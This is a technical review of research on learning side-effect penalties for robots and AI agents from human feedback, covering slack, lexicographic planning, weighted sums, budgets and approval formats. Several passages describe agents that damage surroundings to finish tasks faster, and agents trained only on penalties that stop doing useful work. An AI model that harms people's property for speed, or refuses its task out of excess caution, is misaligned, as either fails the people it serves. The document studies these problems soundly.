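# Learning penalties for negative side effects from different forms of human feedback

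## What a learned side-effect penalty is

A side-effect penalty is a function that scores how much unwanted damage an artificial agent's action does in a given situation. A learned penalty is based on feedback from people who watch the agent, correct it, show it how to do the job or answer its questions. The agent keeps its original objective and uses the penalty to look for a way to do the same job with less damage. Most of the founding work dates from 2020 to 2023, and much of it concerns robots and simulated vehicles.

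*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model of the room includes everything that affects speed, such as the position of the goal and the result of each push. A rug lies on the shortest path, but the model omits what the box does to it because the designers did not think the rug was relevant to the task. The robot therefore pushes the box straight across the rug and dirties it, even though it has not malfunctioned and has done the job perfectly by its only measure, speed.

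### The task as a decision process

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The task reward assigns a number to each action in each state, and the best policy yields the most reward over time.

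Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) build the box problem on a 15-by-15 grid in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. The table lists the symbols and their values for that problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the box problem |
|---|---|---|
| s | state | the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the surface under it |
| a | action | a move to a neighbouring cell |
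| T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | how reliably a push works |
| R_T(s, a) | task reward | −1 per move, since each move takes one unit of time |
| π(s) | policy: the action chosen in s | the robot's route |
| γ | discount factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards | 0.95 |
| R_N(s, a) | side-effect penalty; higher is worse | 0 on bare floor, 5 or 10 for pushing the box over a rug |

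The value of a policy from a given state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads:

V(s) = R_T(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

The primary policy is the one with the highest value for the task reward alone. Suppose the direct route takes 12 moves, three of them over the rug, and a route around the rug takes 16. Without discounting, the task rewards are −12 and −16, so the primary policy crosses the rug. If each rug cell carries a penalty of 5, the direct route has a total penalty of 15 and the detour has none. R_N is meant to record this difference, which R_T leaves out.

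### What counts as a negative side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects of an agent's actions" that occur in addition to the intended ones. This definition excludes changes that nobody minds and harms that the designers already accounted for in the reward.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add the test of whether the effect would still occur if the agent had a perfect method for finding the best policy under its reward. In the rug example it would, because a better planner would only cross the rug more efficiently. The test separates side effects of this kind from accidents that happen while an agent is still learning its task.

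A system can cause negative side effects even when its objective is good. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing on the road. Avoiding obstacles is a good objective, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds into moving. The developers later added it.

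Formally, a trajectory ζ is a sequence of states and actions, and N(ζ, E) is the probability that a side effect occurs when the trajectory takes place in environment E. The function includes the environment because a push that causes a side effect in one place can be harmless on a bare floor.

A side effect may come from a single action or from a whole trajectory. Moving the box over the rug dirties it immediately, so a single state and action are enough to identify the harm. But if the rug wore through only after many crossings, no single crossing would be to blame. The learning method described here handles the single-action case, because R_N assigns a penalty to one action in one state.

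An effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task and never causes it. If the rug covers the entire floor, the dirt is unavoidable. The definition doesn't limit how inefficient that policy can be. Dirt still counts as avoidable if the clean route is ten times as long, although the authors suggest that a user might then prefer to tolerate some dirt.

Side effects also differ in severity. In their experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues assign a penalty of 5 to mild effects and 10 to severe ones. In their box problem, severity depends on the type of surface. In their driving problem, speeding through a puddle is mild when nobody is near and severe when the splash hits a pedestrian. The formal penalty also includes a parameter for the user's tolerance, so the same effect can have different penalties for different users.

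The 2022 work deliberately covers only side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, that always follow from certain actions in certain states, and that do not stop the agent from finishing its task. It excludes safety-critical effects because the agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without losing more than a set amount of task reward, called the slack. This order of priorities is reasonable when the side effect is a dirty rug, but wrong when it is an injury to a person. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order by constraining harm first and letting the agent pursue its own objective within that constraint.

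According to the survey, lesser harms are worth studying because developers generally test for catastrophic failures before release, whereas milder effects happen more often and escape notice. This concern now extends to software agents built on language models, but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly raised it when evaluating those agents. The evidence on learning a penalty from people still comes largely from grid worlds, simulated driving and robot arms.

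### Why the penalty comes from people, after release

If the engineers write the penalty themselves, they must do so without knowing whose homes the robot will clean. Saisubramanian and colleagues recount how a robot vacuum in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. In South Korea, another vacuum caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. More testing would have revealed some of these problems but not all, because homes and habits differ from the settings in which developers test.

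Rewriting the task reward after each complaint is possible, but according to the 2020 paper, it may corrupt the part of the reward that already worked, so the operator would probably have to suspend the system and test it again from the start. Engineers who had carefully checked that a car's model yields to pedestrians would probably have to repeat that work just to change how the car handles puddles. Putting the penalty in a separate function, R_N, leaves the task reward, R_T, unchanged.

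Users also disagree about which side effects matter. *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, with 183 valid responses for each of two cases involving a vacuum that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that takes potholes fast or brakes harshly. Tolerance varied between respondents and with the severity of the effect. People would accept mild to moderate effects but wanted as few as possible. They were generally willing to give the system feedback and to accept a less efficient result, such as a longer route. Respondents only said how they felt about described situations, so the survey supports asking users for feedback but doesn't show how patiently or consistently they would give it.

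### The alternative: penalising change in general

An older approach tries to do without the user. The agent receives a penalty for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is:

R(s_t) = R_T(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

Here s_t is the state at time t, b_t is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) want the penalty to stop an agent from breaking a vase as it crosses a room, but not from breaking the eggs it needs to make an omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty is larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking into the vase, but smaller than the reward for the omelette. Their measure d, called relative reachability, is the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with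 the baseline.

There is a decent argument for penalizing large changes in general instead of listing every disruption to avoid. Making such a list takes a lot of human work, and Krakovna and colleagues doubt that it scales to complicated environments. People have also already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is, according to Lindner and colleagues, a coarse approximation of what people want left alone.

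The first difficulties come from the choice of baseline. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has an incentive to prevent changes that it should leave alone. In one of Krakovna's test environments, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls from the end may put the vase back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues remove both incentives by comparing the effects of each action with the effects of skipping only that action. Lindner and colleagues argue that this also removes the incentive to prevent harm that the agent's earlier actions would cause. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping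 receives the full penalty for the risk that wind may knock over a vase, and closing the door behind it does not reduce that penalty.

A better baseline would still not settle which changes are bad. Attainable utility, a related measure, tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, and it penalises gains in that ability as well as losses. Relative reachability penalises only losses, but it gives every state the same weight, so losing all the states with a clean rug counts no more than losing an equal number that nobody cares about. Both measures lack a judgement of value, which a person supplies by saying "not over the rug". Getting that judgement takes human effort, which the general penalty was meant to save.

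*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops the general penalty further. It builds on attainable utility but allows other scoring functions in its place. It also replaces the fixed λ with a weight that the system adjusts as it runs, which yields a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This is progress on how strongly to penalise, but whether the penalty falls on the right changes still depends on the chosen scoring functions.

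### From answers to a new plan

People can tell the robot about the rug in several formats:

- In an approval, a person says yes or no to one action in one state, such as pushing the box onto the rug.
- In a correction, the person replaces the action the robot took or was about to take.
- With a stop, the person halts the robot without naming a replacement.
- In a demonstration, the person carries out the task in an acceptable way, for example by taking the box around the rug.
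- With a severity label, the person marks an action in a state as causing no, mild or severe side effects.
- In a comparison, the person picks the better of two actions or two routes.
- With a rating, the person gives an action or a route a score.

The framework of Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein collects human feedback, fits a model to it, and then replans the agent's behaviour. The first step produces a list of state-action pairs, each with a penalty of zero if the feedback marks the action as acceptable and a positive number if not. The list is of little use on its own because it covers only the situations that came up during collection.

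The 2022 version uses human feedback on some states to estimate the penalty, R_N, for the rest. It does this with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the box problem, the forest receives only two features of the state: whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface is under it. The coordinates are left out, so an answer about one rug cell applies to every rug cell. This generalisation works only if the agent's state representation includes the surface.

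*Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) keeps the basic scheme but has the forest predict a severity label, then converts that label to a penalty of 0, 5 or 10. It also repeats the cycle of collecting feedback and fitting the forest, using what the robot has learned so far to choose the next questions. Its tests with people used a simulated grid (12 participants) and a robot arm (30 participants).

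For replanning, the robot keeps its states, actions, transitions and task reward, and adds R_N as a second objective. In the 2020 and 2022 versions, it looks for the policy with the lowest penalty among those whose task reward stays within the slack. Keeping the two scores separate avoids converting minutes of pushing into the cost of cleaning a rug. The 2026 version adds the two scores with fixed weights, so someone has to choose that conversion. In the example with routes of 12 and 16 moves, a slack of four moves is enough to send the robot around the rug. If rugs cover the whole floor, the robot still delivers the box, by the permitted route with the lowest expected penalty.

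## Setting how much task performance may be given up

A robot with a learned penalty scores each route on time and side effects, and the fastest route often doesn't have the lowest penalty. Someone has to set the slack, δ, which limits how much longer than the fastest route the robot may take to avoid side effects such as damaging a rug.

### Why the two scores stay separate

Slack is measured in the same unit as the task, so a user can set it as "three more moves" or "two more minutes". Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that this makes the trade-off easier for users to understand and control.

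Slack also limits the harm a bad penalty function can do. If people's answers lead the robot to believe, wrongly, that pushing a box over bare wood is harmful, a slack of three moves means the mistake can add at most three moves on average, because policies must still qualify under the tested task reward. Combining the penalty with the task reward would remove this limit.

The protection is incomplete because slack limits only the total loss of task reward, whatever its source. If a car's task reward combines travel time with a penalty for passing close to pedestrians, the car could use its slack to avoid a puddle by passing closer to them. To prevent this, the designers would have to make pedestrian safety a separate objective.

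When task performance and side effects are scored separately, someone still has to decide how bad each side effect is relative to the others. If the penalty is 5 for a mild stain and 10 for a severe one, two mild stains count as much as one severe stain.

### The ordering and its slack

A strict lexicographic ordering would compare the robot's policies by task reward and consider dirt on the rug only to break ties. Saving a fraction of a second would then justify any amount of dirt. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) loosens the ordering by adding slack, so that policies slightly worse than the best on the first objective are still compared on the second.

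Their model, the lexicographic Markov decision process, has several reward functions, ranked by priority. For side effects it has two, R_T first and R_N second.

The planner starts with the task alone. It computes Q₁(s, a), the expected task reward from taking action a in state s and then doing whatever is best for the task:

Q₁(s, a) = R_T(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V₁(s′)

Here V₁(s′) is the best task value obtainable from the next state. The planner then keeps only the actions that satisfy

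max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)δ,

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s. The left side is the task reward lost by choosing a instead of the best action. Finally, the planner minimises the expected total penalty using only the actions it has kept.

The factor (1 − γ) prevents small losses from adding up to more than δ. If the agent gives up η at every step forever, its total discounted loss is η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), which is exactly δ when η = (1 − γ)δ. Wray and colleagues use this to prove that, from any state, the final policy is at most δ worse than the best one.

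### Estimating the slack

Users may have no idea how much delay a clean route would need. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a procedure that works it out once the side effects are known:

1. Find the best policy for the task alone and record its expected reward from the start state, V*.
2. Disable each action in every state where it causes a side effect.
3. Look for the best policy again with the remaining actions. If no policy can complete the task, return δ = ∞.
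4. Otherwise, record the new expected reward, V̂, and return δ = |V* − V̂|.

In their driving problem, a move has a cost of 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and only fast driving splashes water. Suppose the quickest route crosses four puddles. Step 2 disables fast driving at all four. Without discounting, slowing down at each puddle adds 4 to the cost of the route, so the slack is at most 4. It is less if driving around any of the puddles adds less than slowing down for them.

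A proof by contradiction shows that δ is the minimum slack. Avoiding all side effects cannot require more than δ, because the policy from step 3 uses no harmful action and loses exactly δ. If less than δ were enough, some harmless policy would have a higher task reward than V̂. But that policy would also have been available in step 3, and an exact planner would have chosen it.

Both halves of the proof depend on an exact planner and on correct knowledge of which actions cause side effects. A learned penalty can be wrong about those actions. If it fails to mark a rug as harmful, the estimated slack may be too small. If it wrongly marks the floor of the only doorway as harmful, the estimate becomes infinite.

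An infinite result means that the side effect is unavoidable, not that the agent should have unlimited slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that an agent with very high slack may fail to do its job while trying to limit side effects. They let the user set the slack when the estimate is infinite, or when it is finite but longer than the user will tolerate.

The procedure gives a finite result only if the robot can avoid every side effect. If the robot has to cross a doormat, the result is infinite, even if a short detour would spare the large rug in the next room. Reversing the two calculations would give a finite answer. The planner would first find the lowest penalty with which the task can still be completed, then the fastest policy with that penalty. The difference between that policy's task reward and V* is the slack needed to do as little harm as possible.

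### When the right slack still rules out the detour

Suppose the robot can reach its goal in 10 moves over the rug or 13 moves around it. Each move costs 1, pushes always work, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The robot chooses a route at the start and can't switch. The discounted cost of n moves is 1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05.

- Over the rug: (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/0.05 ≈ 8.03
- Around the rug: (1 − 0.95¹³)/0.05 ≈ 9.73

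The estimation procedure therefore returns a slack of about 1.71, which should be just enough for the detour. But the action restriction allows a loss of only (1 − 0.95) × 1.71 ≈ 0.085 in any one state. The first step of the detour has a Q₁ value 1.71 below that of the direct route, so the planner discards it. The robot crosses the rug even though the user has granted enough slack for the detour.

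The restriction is too tight here because it is set as if the agent lost task reward at every step. On the detour, the robot gives up 1.71 only once, at the fork, and each later move is the best one available.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Wray and colleagues, which shows that every policy the restriction allows is within δ of the best, but not that the restriction allows every policy within δ. They describe their value for η as a worst-case guarantee and say that users can relax it.

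Raising the slack is a poor remedy. The restriction would admit the detour only at δ ≈ 34.2, because 0.05 × 34.2 ≈ 1.71. A robot that never arrived would have a discounted task reward of −20, only about 12 less than the direct route, so a slack of 34 sets no real limit on performance. Wasting one move loses at most 1 unit of task reward, so the looser restriction would allow it in every state. If the robot could wait, it could stand at the start forever without dirtying the rug or incurring any penalty.

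A better remedy is to apply the slack once, to the whole task. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, attribute this approach to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), who turned the problem into a series of constrained ones. With one task and one penalty, the steps are:

1. Find the lowest expected task cost from the start state.
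2. Add δ to it to get a budget.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those whose expected task cost is within the budget.

In the rug example, the budget is 8.03 + 1.71, which is about 9.73 when added before rounding, and the detour just fits within it. Miura and colleagues state that restricting actions state by state excludes too many actions, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

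Step 3 is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action in each state. One set of equations requires the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. Expected task cost and expected penalty are both weighted sums of these variables, so the budget adds only one linear constraint.

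The solution may be a randomised policy. Suppose there is no discounting, and the 10-move direct route crosses three rug cells with a penalty of 5 each, 15 in total. With a slack of two moves, the robot can't take the 13-move detour every time, but it can take it on two trips out of three, for an average of 12 moves and an average penalty of 5. A robot that always took the same route would have to cross the rug every time to stay within the slack.

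This behaviour might surprise a user, because the slack was two moves but most trips take three extra. The limit applies to the average over trips, and the rug still gets dirty on one trip in three. Miura and colleagues note that policies without randomness remain useful when people need to interpret them, but finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on every large problem.

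Experiments compared whole-task slack with the state-by-state method. In a simulated search-and-rescue problem, rescue time could be given up to save fuel. As the allowed loss of time varied, the state-by-state method produced sudden jumps in time and fuel, whereas whole-task slack produced a smoother trade-off. On one racing track, the state-by-state method failed to give up any time for the other objectives, although its scores on them were not much worse.

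Whole-task slack can take more computation, since a plain linear program has to cover every state. On an open racing track with 74,636 states, the linear program took 362 seconds at the smallest slack tested, while a search that generated only 3,766 of the states took 23 seconds. On another track, the search was slower (379 seconds against 58), so which method is faster depends on the problem.

### The 2022 slack experiments

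Saisubramanian and colleagues tested how much the slack matters in versions of the box and driving problems where the side effects were avoidable. They set the slack to between 40% and 100% of the estimated value. The robots had learned their penalties from 7,000 queries for each form of human feedback, or from 100 episodes of exploring on their own. The researchers then ran each new policy 100 times and averaged the results.

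As the slack increased, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average task cost hardly changed. The researchers conclude that their estimates of the slack are reasonable, which is fair for these grids. But the estimated slack was typically within 15% of the expected task cost, so little task performance could be lost. The experiment doesn't show what happens in a home where the route that avoids side effects takes twice as long.

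*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, the earlier version of this work, reports that changing the slack made no difference for some forms of feedback, and attributes this to the limits of those forms. For example, a robot that hasn't learned that the rug matters won't go around it, even if it is allowed more time.

When side effects are unavoidable, the estimation procedure gives no finite value for the slack. The researchers instead set it to 15% of the expected task cost, because the estimates for avoidable effects had mostly fallen within that range. Robots with this slack still reduced the penalty in box problems where every path had side effects, although some forms of feedback did worse because they couldn't separate mild effects from severe ones. The 15% was convenient for the experiment, but the results don't show that it is a good default elsewhere. The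 2020 paper also mentions similar results for driving, but according to the 2022 paper the driving problem has no unavoidable side effects, since the car can always slow down.

These results are hard to reconcile with the per-state restriction that both papers give as part of their method. Slowing down at a puddle adds about one unit of cost at that moment. With γ = 0.95, the restriction would allow this only if the slack were at least 20, far more than 15% of the cost of crossing a 15-by-15 grid. Some of the improvement could come from routes of equal length that miss the puddles, because the restriction always allows ties. But ties need no slack, so they don't explain why the penalty fell further as the slack grew. The planner probably enforced the slack more loosely than the formula implies. Anyone who reimplements the method from the formula should test it on a small example with a known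 detour.

### Weighted sums and budgets

A weighted sum or a budget can replace slack in trading task reward against the penalty. A weighted sum, R_T − wR_N, subtracts the weighted penalty from the task reward, where w is the amount of task reward that one penalty point is worth. A budget sets a fixed limit on either the task reward or the penalty and optimises the other. The table applies each method to the example, without discounting, for a robot that must choose one of the two routes.

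| Method | Number to set | Who can set it | The robot takes the detour if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | extra moves beyond the fastest route | the user who puts up with the delay | the slack is at least 3 |
| Task budget | total number of moves | whoever knows the deadline or battery life | the budget is at least 13 |
| Harm budget | highest total penalty | whoever answers for the damage | the budget is below 15 |
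| Weighted sum | moves per penalty point | someone who can put a price on the damage | the weight is above 0.2 |

A weighted sum suits cases in which someone knows how much task performance is worth giving up to avoid a given amount of harm. A cleaning company, for example, may know what an hour of robot time costs and what it charges to clean a rug. With a weighted sum, the robot's choice depends on the amount of harm. At a weight of 0.3, each rug cell counts as 1.5 moves, so the robot makes the three-move detour to spare three cells, which count as 4.5 moves, but not to spare one.

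A robot given slack does not weigh the task performance it loses against the reduction in penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which a slack of 25% of the task value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. A robot with the larger slack will use all of it to remove that remaining penalty, even if the user would think the reduction too small to justify the lost performance.

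Miura and colleagues point out that it is hard to find weights that strike the right balance, and that the wrong ones can lead to unexpected behaviour. A weight also doesn't let the user control delay directly. In the example, the robot switches from 10 moves to 13 when the weight passes 0.2, whether or not the user can accept three extra moves.

Some routes will not be chosen at any weight. Suppose a third route takes 12 moves and has a penalty of 10. It adds two moves to the direct route and saves 5 penalty points, so it is better only if the weight is above 0.4. It is one move shorter than the detour but adds 10 penalty points, so it is better than the detour only if the weight is below 0.1. No weight satisfies both conditions. A user who could spare only two moves and wanted the same route every time would need the third route, which would be chosen with a slack of two moves.

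Wray and colleagues prove a more general result, that a weighted sum can't always reproduce the best lexicographic policy. Their proof uses an example in which the order of the two objectives differs between states, so no single weight works in all of them. The proof doesn't carry over directly to the side-effect problem, where the task comes first in every state. With one ordering, a finite number of states and no slack, a small enough weight on the penalty gives the same result as the strict ordering.

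Speed is a minor reason to prefer weights. On a road map of New York City, Wray and colleagues needed about 14,500 seconds to plan with a weighted sum and 16,200 seconds with their state-by-state lexicographic method on the same processor.

Saisubramanian and colleagues used a weighted sum as a baseline, choosing a weight of 0.8 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.9. With a model of side effects learned from random queries, the baseline performed poorly however many queries they allowed. It did much better with a perfect model, sometimes coming close to an agent that knew every side effect in advance, so the failure came largely from errors in the learned model. The comparison is loose because the researchers had to adapt a method designed for different assumptions.

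More recently, *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained language-model agents with a reward for the final outcome and a fixed penalty for each forbidden action, such as a destructive shell command. It scaled the two signals separately before combining them. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through real shell commands, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Because success was so low in both cases, the test gives little evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a competent agent's success. In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, success stayed high while violations fell to near zero. The penalties came from fixed rules rather than people's judgements, so these results are evidence about combining a penalty with a task reward,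 not about learning the penalty from human feedback.

Budgets suit cases with a real limit. If the battery lasts for 13 moves, the operator should state that limit. If a landlord will accept a certain amount of wear on the floor, a harm budget expresses that directly, but it requires a cost function for wear. That function can be learned from people's judgements of whole trajectories.

The main risk with a budget is that no policy can meet it. A limit of 13 moves is reasonable when the goal is 10 moves away but impossible to meet when it is 20 moves away. A slack of three moves works in both cases because it is measured from the fastest route. Miura and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a problem with slack has a solution that reaches the goal whenever the ordinary task has one. They recommend a budget when the limits are clear in advance, and slack when it is easier to state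 an acceptable deviation from the best result.

Planners can also compute a range of trade-offs and let the user choose among them. In the rug example, the user would choose between no extra moves with a penalty of 15 and three extra moves with no penalty. With many objectives, the list of options may be too long to present. With only a task and a penalty, this is probably the most practical way to choose the slack, because users can see how much the extra moves would reduce the penalty before they decide.

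### Should the task come first?

Slack limits how many extra moves the robot will make to avoid harm, however bad the harm is. With a slack of three moves, the robot will make three extra moves to avoid a trace of dust, but it will ruin a carpet if avoiding that always takes four. Raising the penalty for ruining the carpet from 10 to 10,000 changes nothing, because the planner has already discarded the four-move detour.

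Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to mild side effects, and for these it is sensible to put the task first. The owner bought the robot to move boxes and will probably put up with some dirt. A robot that put protecting the rug first might not move them at all. Saisubramanian and colleagues also discuss an earlier method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which the agent asks people which features of its surroundings it may change and stops work if side effects are unavoidable. That is a poor result for a household robot, which would have to stop in a room with wall-to-wall carpet if it was not allowed to dirty the carpet.

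But no one can easily guarantee that the side effects will be mild before knowing what they are. A user's answers may reveal that the robot's route frightens a child or blocks a fire exit. The robot would learn a high penalty for this, but it would still give up no more task performance than its slack allows.

Putting safety first can lead an agent to stop doing its task. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) discusses earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues in which an agent had to meet a safety threshold before pursuing its task. The method could find good policies, but agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of crossing the threshold was too high. When Li and Shi trained language-model agents with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing was the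 safest course.

Smith and colleagues propose replacing the threshold with a smooth function. One of the functions they propose scores a gain of x as ln(x + 1) and a loss of x as 1 − eˣ, then adds up the scores for all objectives. A gain of 3 scores about 1.4, a loss of 1 about −1.7 and a loss of 3 about −19. A gain in speed can therefore make up for mild harm but almost never for severe harm. In grid-world tests, this function learned faster than the threshold method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training.

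The exponential function brings back the problem of units. If the scale is made ten times larger, the loss of 3 becomes a loss of 30, and the exponential makes it outweigh everything else. Smith and colleagues report that the function was relatively robust to changes of scale in their tests, but someone still has to decide how a minute of delay compares with a stain.

The order of objectives can also depend on the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) describes a car that puts pedestrian safety first in busy urban areas and travel time first on highways. The planner computes a separate policy for each context and then combines them. Because the policies follow different orderings, one may send the car into an area and another may send it straight back. The planner therefore checks whether the car can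 reach its goal from every state and, if not, revises the policies for the least important contexts first. It can infer which context applies where from a few expert demonstrations.

This makes the ordering more flexible, but people still have to write the order for each context, and their choices are open to dispute. In the example, a car in a construction zone prioritizes avoiding uneven surfaces over pedestrian safety. Many people would want the opposite order, particularly with workers on the road.

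For a household robot, a reasonable compromise would be to put avoiding severe side effects first, the task second, and avoiding mild side effects third. The model of Wray and colleagues already allows any number of objectives, so it could handle these three without new mathematics. The robot would take a detour of any length to avoid a severe effect but only a short one to avoid a mild one. It would need a small tolerance on the first objective, since otherwise it would give up the whole job for the slightest reduction in risk. If a severe effect were unavoidable, the robot would stop, and someone would have to rearrange the room or cancel the job. The severity labels would matter a great deal, because a user who marked every stain as severe could stop the robot from working.

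## Asking people to approve or disapprove actions

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' procedure, the robot picks state-action pairs at random, without repeats, and asks a person to approve or disapprove each one. It learns a penalty of 0 for approved pairs and a positive penalty, k, for disapproved ones. The value of k is fixed because disapproval doesn't reveal how bad the harm would be. The researchers set it to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in their experiments.

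Random draws cover the whole room, including places the robot rarely visits, but they waste questions when harm is rare. A 15-by-15 grid has 450 states if the robot can be in each cell either pushing the box or not. If a rug covers three cells, only three of those states have the box on the rug, so about one question in 150 concerns the damage the robot needs to learn about.

### Strict answers, lenient answers and severity labels

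Suppose an agent pushes a box across a room that has bare floor, a doormat and a wool rug. Each cell of doormat the box crosses is mild harm, with a true penalty of 5, and each cell of rug is severe harm, with a true penalty of 10. A strict person disapproves of every action that has a side effect, while a lenient person disapproves only when the side effect is severe. The person can also label harm as mild or severe, a format that *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* calls annotated approval.

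Suppose also that the robot has only two routes to its goal, which are equally long. One crosses three cells of doormat and the other crosses two cells of rug. For k = 10, the table shows the penalties the robot learns from each kind of answer and the route it then takes.

| Answers | Bare floor | Doormat | Rug | Doormat route | Rug route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | doormat |
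| Strict | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | rug |
| Lenient | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | doormat |
| Severity labels | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | doormat |

With strict answers, the robot crosses the rug because it can only count harmful cells. Lenient answers produce the right route here, but they would produce the same route even if it crossed five doormat cells. Its true penalty would then be 25, compared with 20 for the rug route. Lenient answers also leave the robot indifferent between dirtying one doormat cell and eight.

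Giving mild and severe side effects the same penalty does no damage when the slack allows a clean route. A strict person approves only harmless actions, so if the random forest generalises correctly from the answers, a route with a learned penalty of zero is clean. Lenient approval is worse in that case, since the robot will cross the doormat to save a single move. When side effects were unavoidable, strict approval was one of the formats that did worse in the experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues. The same problem can arise with avoidable side effects if every clean route is too long for the slack, because the robot must then choose between kinds of harm.

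If all the answers are strict and the robot plans with slack, the size of k doesn't affect how the routes rank, because doubling k doubles every route's penalty. The size does matter with a weighted sum, where recording a penalty of 10 instead of 5 for the doormat makes the robot accept a detour up to twice as long to avoid it.

Mixing feedback formats can also produce contradictory labels. *Adaptive querying* records a plain no as severe, even if the person would have called the harm mild. If the robot asks a yes-or-no question about one cell of doormat and asks for a severity label for another, it can record "severe" and "mild" for the same surface even though the person answered consistently. It would be more accurate to record the plain no as "mild or severe" and use the severity labels to determine which.

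Outside a simulation, people don't say whether they are being strict or lenient. The wording of the question probably has a large effect, since "Does this do any harm?" invites a strict answer and "Is this all right?" a lenient one. Asking both questions yields the severity label, because mild harm is whatever a person calls harmful but would still allow. If the question isn't worded carefully, some members of a household may answer strictly and others leniently. If half of them object to the doormat being dirtied, the forest averages 10 and 0 and predicts a penalty of about 5. This matches the correct penalty only by coincidence, because it reflects how many people object rather than how bad the damage is.

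### Proposed and executed actions

The robot can ask a person to judge an action before or after taking it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes feedback on behaviour a person has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. Observed behaviour comes from the agent's current policy, whereas hypothetical behaviour can come from any source.

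Asking about an action before the robot takes it can prevent the harm, and the question can be about a room the robot has never entered. But the person has to imagine the result. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to judge actions in isolation, because a single action doesn't show what the agent is doing overall. For example, it is hard to decide whether to approve "move east from this cell" without knowing whether the robot will then turn or continue over the rug.

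After the robot acts, the person can see the dirt on the rug and may notice effects they would never have predicted. This is a large advantage when nobody has a list of the side effects beforehand. However, the rug is already dirty by then, and the answers cover only the places the robot has been. If it has always crossed the rug in the lounge, it has no answers about the carpet in the study, and the first detour that seems harmless may cross that carpet. The robot therefore has to collect more answers each time it replans. Neither kind of question reveals harm that appears slowly, such as wear.

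When people give feedback live, it can also be unclear which action they meant. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) say that feedback usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the action. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken between 6 and 24 more actions by then. They therefore assigned feedback to the action six steps earlier. Assigning it to the wrong action could place the penalty on the bare floor beyond the rug. A robot can avoid this problem by stopping to wait for an answer.

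A person watching a robot may also say nothing. Metz and colleagues note that when people are free to comment or not, their silence can be read as agreement. This is risky when learning about side effects, because the person may have looked away. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) models the chance that a person responds, because people don't always give feedback even when the agent acts correctly, and some give far more than others.

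### Judging against what the agent usually does

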